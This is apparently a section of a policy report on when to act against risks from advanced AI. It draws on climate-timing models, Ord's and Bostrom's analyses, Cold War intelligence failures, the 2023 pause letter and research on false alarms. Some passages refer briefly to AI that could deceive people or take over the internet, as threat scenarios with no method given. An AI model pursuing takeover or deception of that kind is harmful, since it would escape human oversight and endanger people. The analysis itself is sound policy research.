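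When Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed that people would not learn the ceiling until 2035, a later date than in their first case, the best cut for 2020 rose from 14% to 21%. In this model, a longer wait for the evidence is a reason to do more in the meantime, though many people would expect the opposite.

The IPCC's *Progress since the Second Assessment Report on Decision Analytical Frameworks* points out an important limitation of the model, which assumes that people must meet the ceiling at any cost once they know what it is. Until 2020, they therefore have to keep a ceiling of 450 within reach, even though there is only a one-in-three chance that they will need it. If they could decide that 450 had become too expensive and accept some extra warming, they would have less reason to cut emissions early. For AI, the assumption that a limit must be met at any cost seems more reasonable for a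 danger such as extinction than for job losses.

### Starting with the slowest work

Early action can also make sense without uncertainty. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, assumed that the world knows exactly how much carbon it can still emit. They objected to models in which people freely choose how much to cut each year, because cuts come from investments like insulation and clean power stations, which take time to build and then reduce emissions for decades. Hurrying is also expensive, because insulating every building in a country within three months would take far more skilled workers than there are.

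The two kinds of model lead to different first-year plans, even with the same costs and the same limit on total emissions. In the dial model, the world should spend $100 billion in the first year and cut emissions by 12 billion tonnes, or about 40%, which is hardly possible. In the investment model, it should spend $300 billion in the first year and cut emissions by less than one billion tonnes. So a large early effort may be right even when it has produced almost no results yet.

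Beginning with the more expensive work can also be right. In one simulation, paying $25 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide in industry could be better than paying $15 in buildings, because industry had more emissions to cut and was harder to change.

For AI, the slowest work is probably inspection, judging by Guest's sample of past agreements, so work on it should start before anyone is sure that a limit will be necessary. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues take the goal as given, however, so their result can help people decide what to do first but not whether to seek a correction at all.

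### How much of this carries over to AI?

The most useful finding from the climate models comes from Ha-Duong and colleagues, who concluded that early emissions cuts are worth making if people may have to stay below a ceiling that they would otherwise reach within the time the energy system takes to change. In this report's terms, early action is worthwhile when the time available may be no longer than the response time. For AI, the estimated response time is two to ten years, and in the forecasts discussed earlier the important events fall between 2027 and 2040. The condition holds for most of these forecasts. It is doubtful only for the latest ones, which would leave time to wait a few years and still complete a correction that takes the usual time.

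Two of the arguments for delay are weaker for AI. The first is discounting, which makes little difference over a few years. At 5% a year, a cost three years away still counts for 86% of its full value. The second is that technical progress makes precautions better. Stronger AI may help with safety research, but the progress that produces it also brings the danger closer, whereas the progress that makes solar panels cheaper doesn't speed up global warming.

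Another difference is that people who start late in the climate models pay more but still meet the ceiling, whereas no amount of money would help after a point of no return for AI. The case for starting early is stronger if such a point is near. If none exists, people could still change course later at a higher price, and the gradual costs in the climate models would be a better guide.

### A message from the aliens

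Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has a thought experiment about people who think it is too soon to worry about superhuman AI. An advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. Russell argued that this would be absurd, and that people were responding to the prospect of superhuman AI in much the same way.

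The story does show that a distant or uncertain date is no excuse for ignoring something important. Nobody would put off all preparation because the aliens might arrive in 50 years instead of 30. People also wouldn't know how long the preparation would take, which is a reason to start finding out immediately.

The alien story proves less than it seems to, because the aliens have announced that they are coming. In the two-period example, this is like raising the chance of danger from 20% to 100%. Waiting would then cost 10 + 100(1 − *q*), which is never less than the cost of acting now, because there is no longer any uncertainty about the danger to make waiting worthwhile. A message with a 20% chance of being genuine would be a closer comparison, and whether to wait would again depend on *q*.

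People can also delay AI, unlike the aliens' arrival, though delay has drawbacks of its own. Finally, the story leaves open whether humanity should start by building weapons, training linguists, or spending a decade working out which of these it needs.

### Which work to do early

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people are "nearsighted" about time, meaning that the further off a threat is, the less they know about its form and how to prevent it. Someone who spends ten years trying to make one kind of AI safe may learn that another kind mattered more, that regulation would have been more useful, or that the companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

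Other kinds of work are also worth more if people do them early. Changing course early saves effort that a group would otherwise waste heading in the wrong direction, and people who train early can use their new skills for longer. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement early on could bring in people who do a hundred hours of work later, although fast growth might also change the movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

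Some steps also have to be done in order, as when builders finish one storey before starting the next. Ord was least sure how much this matters, and noted that examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Past agreements suggest that governments need longer.

A later addition to the essay, which Ord credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives a reason to do some direct work early after all. If the danger comes sooner than people expect, few of them will have worked on it, so each person's contribution will matter more. Suppose an extra year of work is worth 1/*n*, where *n* is the total number of person-years done before the danger arrives. As an invented example, *n* might be 200 if it arrives soon and 20,000 if it arrives late. Even with only a 5% chance of happening, the early arrival would account for 84% of the expected value of an extra year's work now.

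Ord's 2014 advice relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, about 25 years away. By late 2026, several forecasters expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, so there may not be time to train new recruits. Researchers can also now study systems much like the ones they fear, which helps them tell which work will be useful. Building a movement was probably the better choice in 2014, but by the same reasoning, most people who already have the skills should now be doing direct work.

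Ord still thinks the date is very uncertain, and writes in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin it down. He argues that people should plan for this uncertainty as a group, with a portfolio of different kinds of work. That is sensible, since a movement that planned only for 2027 would be in trouble if the danger came in 2040.

Ord also thinks waiting may make agreement easier. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views, people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they will only need to look at what existing systems can do. The United States and China might then agree not to build superintelligence. This depends on gradual progress, because if AI improved suddenly, the decision lag might shrink just as the time available ran out.

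### When delay costs lives

So far, this section has treated the harm from acting as a single number. For AI, acting usually means delaying, and delay could do great harm if advanced AI would cure diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, tries to account for that harm. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will die eventually if nothing changes.

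Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

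A more realistic model allows people to delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. In each year of delay, about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. Roughly speaking, waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's research will lower the risk of catastrophe by more than this. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best delay.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
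|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. When safety research is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense mainly when the speed of research is between these extremes, or when the risk is extremely high.

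These results are sensitive to details. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once. But if people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for much less.

Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. In several scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has such a system to measure. In one scenario, the best pause is about nine months if AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year until AGI arrives. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should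 move quickly to AGI and then wait briefly before deploying it fully.

### The replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom concludes, more cautiously, that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive today and leaves future generations for another paper. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that this assumption settles the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, the critic said, earlier generations should have gambled everything on any slim chance of living forever, and humanity might have died out long ago. Another critic objected that living people also care about their children and about the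 world not ending, which a count of life-years omits.

Bostrom's model can show how much this matters. Suppose the only aim is human survival, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year (an invented figure). If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is just under 1% instead of about 19%. A disagreement about values can therefore change the answer far more than most disagreements about how AI works.

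Bostrom replied that he thinks this view of ethics deserves some weight, though he does not hold it all things considered. He added that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The critic accepted that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. That seems right, but anyone who prefers the 29-year delay should also accept that about 1.8 billion people would die in that time at today's rate, and that a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them.

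In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concluded that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole. Binder found it worrying that it would be rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept even more risk. In a race, the people who decide when to launch may be selfish in this way.

Bostrom's paper also returns to the problem of irreversible precautions. He worries that if a pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A pause could also become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up.

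This makes slow response a problem for Bostrom's plan too. A nine-month pause would outlast a lead of a few months, so several companies, and probably two governments, would have to join it. If they needed years to agree on the pause and arrange the checks, they would have to start that work well before AGI arrived, even if they intended to race until then.

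## Can claims of urgency mislead or do harm?

Arguments for acting early usually start with the claim that time is short. Some people who made this claim about other technologies were wrong about the danger. Others were right but proposed a bad remedy, or people had stopped listening to them by the time it mattered.

### The race against a German bomb

The American and British atomic bomb projects began out of fear that Germany would build one first. Scientists in Germany had split uranium in 1938, and many people thought the country might have a two-year lead, according to the Nuclear Museum. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) finds that the fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American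 ones were due.

Compton had seen no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were as clever as American ones and knew the same things. The Germans did know that a bomb was possible, but at about the time Compton was writing, they decided not to give it priority. They thought it would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Wellerstein considers Compton's fear genuine, but says it also served Compton's aim of speeding up the American project.

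The fear faded much more slowly than it had spread. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that they were "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November investigators following the Allied armies through Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb. The project continued, and nine months later the United States used two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no bomb either.

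According to Wellerstein, only one scientist, the Polish physicist Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory when the German threat ended. *Rotblat Account* says the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Inertia often works this way, with people finding new reasons to continue a project. Security officers also forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his example could not encourage others to leave.

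The urgency behind the Manhattan Project outlasted the reason for it, but the original alarm was not foolish. In 1942 the United States and Germany really were in similar positions, and nobody in America could have known what Germany would decide. Too little alarm can also be a mistake. The German physicists underestimated the Americans, and the Americans then underestimated the Soviet Union, whose first atomic bomb came almost four years before the earliest date American experts had thought probable, as Houghton recounts. The Manhattan Project had no point at which someone with the power to stop it had to ask whether the original reason still held.

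### The missile gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. That estimate collapsed when CIA economists worked out from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. But in 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, and that November a new American estimate put the Soviet force at 500 missiles by the end of 1962. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that there was no solid evidence for the figure. Air Force analysts had largely reused the old bomber estimate for missiles.

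The table shows how many intercontinental missiles the American services thought the Soviet Union would have ready to fire in 1961. The later figures come from the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate from which the Air Force dissented.

| Source of the estimate | Made in early 1960, for mid-1961 | Made in September 1961 |
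|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | About 50 |
| CIA | 140 | 10 to 25 |
| Army and Navy | About 50 | 10 to 25 |

The Soviet Union had four. The error arose partly because, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the estimates given to Congress until January 1960 covered what the Soviet Union could build, not what it probably would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the mistake. He boasted of turning out missiles like sausages because he knew he was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage.

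John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960. Within months of taking office, his officials knew that the United States was ahead, but the country still built about 1,000 intercontinental missiles. McNamara (1967) counted another 656 launchers on submarines in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*. The historian Tim Naftali said in the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that Kennedy had asked why the country needed so many. The answer was political, since nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviet Union later started a large programme and pulled ahead. Kaplan thought the build-up might have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, but others think the Soviets would have built their missiles regardless.

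Even correcting the mistake was risky. In late 1961 a senior American official announced publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali believes that once his bluff was exposed, Khrushchev tried to frighten the Americans in other ways, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy could have told Khrushchev through their private channel instead.

One response to the alarm worked well. President Eisenhower had ordered spy planes and then satellites, and the first successful satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights together. People who fear a rival's AI programme could likewise respond by finding out what the rival is doing, which helps whether or not the fear is justified.

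What people say is urgent also matters. A warning that a rival is about to win is a reason to speed up. If the race is a stag hunt, a warning that the technology could kill everyone is a reason to slow down together. Warnings about AI often carry both messages, because a system that could take over the internet also sounds like a weapon worth having first. In his essay, Amodei asks for a slower pace but promises that the United States need not lose its lead. Within days, President Trump had rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). That fear long predates the essay, which did little to calm it.

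### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but no leading company agreed to the pause.

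Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

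This argument is strong when applied to research. Suppose researchers learn as much in a month with today's models as they did in ten months with those of 2023. A six-month pause in 2023 would then have been worth 18 days of research now. It might not have delayed the leading company much either, since Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

But the letter also proposed that laboratories use the time to agree on shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, and that governments use it to set up capable regulators. Neither task required a model worth studying. Amodei's first step in 2026, outside evaluators working inside the companies, is close to the auditing that the letter described. If companies had begun it in 2023, the evaluators might have had three years' practice before the break-in at Hugging Face.

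Meanwhile, inertia grew because a slowdown came to threaten far more money. Investors valued OpenAI at a little under $30 billion in spring 2023 and at more than a trillion by September 2026. If a correction that takes two to ten years had started with the letter in 2023, it would have finished between 2025 and 2033, possibly before the 2027 dates. Starting in autumn 2026 would miss those dates, since the correction would finish in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

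This reply also has a weakness, because the two to ten years are counted from the point of general alarm, which the letter did not produce. So Amodei is probably right that a pause in training would have gained little in 2023, but "too early to pause" was never a good reason to delay setting up auditors and regulators.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

If people keep announcing deadlines that pass without consequence, others may ignore a real one. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and researchers can count them.

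Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with five years of warnings in their counties. About 30% lived in counties where every warning had been false. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and those who believed false alarms were common were actually more likely to take shelter.

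Other studies found different results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a real warning what they had done in response. Again, the true share of false alarms did not predict what people believed that share to be, but this time it did predict how they behaved. Lim and colleagues also cite an economic analysis of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, which found that they killed and injured more people in places with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

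False alarms probably do some harm, but people still respond to tornado warnings even though most of them are wrong. Sheltering from a tornado takes only a few minutes, while slowing down AI would demand far more. Hurricanes are a closer comparison because evacuation is expensive, and Trainor and colleagues report that earlier research found no such harm from false alarms about hurricanes.

A warning with the wrong date may also do less damage than a warning of something that never comes. In laboratory experiments on spotting road hazards, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that early warning sounds helped people react about 0.4 seconds faster even though one in five was mistimed. When the errors included false alarms, the sounds did not help at all. (The experiments also differed in how common the hazards were, so the false alarms may not be the whole explanation.)

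AI has had both kinds of error. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Missed promises like this damaged the field's credibility. A 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill compared them with the results, and Britain cut its funding for AI research. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics brought this up for years.

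More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress instead. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for skilled forecasters to predict AI's score on a set of competition mathematics problems in June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. Around the same time Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. These forecasts were only about ability, and someone who predicts that correctly can still be wrong about whether it will lead to disaster.

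When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, forecasters lose more credibility the more confidently they dated it. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that a forecaster is right and that there is no danger at all, and then five years pass without a disaster. If the forecaster had given a 90% chance of disaster within those five years, the listener should now think there is a 9% chance that the forecaster was right. If the forecaster had said 10% a year, it would be 37%. Forecasters who are unsure of the date should therefore say so, even though a firm deadline gets more attention.

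### Who gains from the hurry?

Urgency can also benefit the people who call for it. Karpf objects that Amodei's three steps would all help Anthropic, which was already winning the race, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but not worried enough to delay putting the company on the stock market. (Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to do so on 26 October.)

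Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators working alongside the staff earn a fifth of that, the good ones will eventually apply to Anthropic. If they earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He thinks inspectors inside banks can do their job because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

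Besides shutting out smaller rivals, a slowdown might help the leading companies in other ways. The EconoTimes article suggests that it could delay stricter laws and let the leaders concentrate on profits. It adds that a pause would be a convenient excuse if progress were levelling off anyway. That suspicion now looks weak, since METR found in November that progress was still very fast.

The missile gap shows that suspicion of people's motives can be useful but can also mislead. The highest estimates of Soviet missiles came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower figures. Few people took them seriously because the two services had an obvious motive, but the figures were the closest to the truth. McNamara, in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, insisted that the Air Force had made its estimate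 in good faith. So when someone stands to gain from a claim, it is better to have somebody else check it than to assume it is false.

That supports Karpf's conclusion that company heads should not set the pace, but it does not show that the pace is safe. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at the other companies, so he and Karpf disagree less about this than they seem to. They disagree more over who writes the rules. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Using its existing powers would be quick and would not depend on the companies' proposals.

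### Laws passed in a crisis

Laws written in a hurry can last much longer than the emergency. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress was worried about some of the new surveillance powers and set them to expire at the end of 2005, but it then made most of them permanent. The government used one of the powers that remained to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 an official watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, could not find a case in which this had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

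A crisis can also produce a good law. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and that law is still the basis of American drug regulation. Its supporters had been promoting versions of it in Congress since 1933, so legislators did not have to write it from scratch during the crisis.

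Preparing a crisis law in advance doesn't guarantee that it will be good. Much of the Patriot Act was also ready in advance, because the Justice Department had wanted some of its powers for years. In a crisis, legislators seem to favour whatever draft is available. Some of the most detailed drafts on AI come from the companies, which is a reason for legislators and independent researchers to write their own now. An expiry date is worth including, but the Patriot Act suggests that it offers weak protection unless somebody has to show that the law worked before it can be renewed.

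### What a sound claim of urgency contains

People can act sensibly on a claim of urgency if it comes with a deadline, an estimate of how long the response will take, an action somebody can take now, and a result that would show the claim is wrong. The table applies this test to three of the warnings above.

| Warning | Deadline | Time needed | Action proposed | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
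| Compton, 1942 | German bombs in 1943 | An American bomb by 1944 | Speed up the American project | No German bomb by the end of 1943 |
| Pause letter, 2023 | None | At least six months | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 | Nothing specific |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI able to take over the internet by March to September 2027 | An extra year or two for alignment research | Evaluators first, then coordinated limits | No such ability by September 2027, though he says only that it "could" exist |

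Compton's warning does surprisingly well because it was specific enough to be proved wrong. That happened at the end of 1943, but the project's leaders did not treat it as a reason to reconsider. By his own figures, the American bomb would also have come a year too late to deter the first German one. The 2023 letter does worst, because the six months it asked for was very little time to write safety rules and set up regulators, and the letter did not say when they had to be ready.

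A warning can fail this test and still be true. Somebody who shouts "fire" doesn't state a response time, and people should leave the building anyway. But leaving a building is easy, and the more people would have to give up to act on a warning, the more of these details they need. Amodei's warning doesn't include a probability. A 5% chance and a 50% chance of AI that could take over the internet within a year would justify very different measures. Without a probability, nobody will be able to tell how wrong he was if September 2027 passes without incident.
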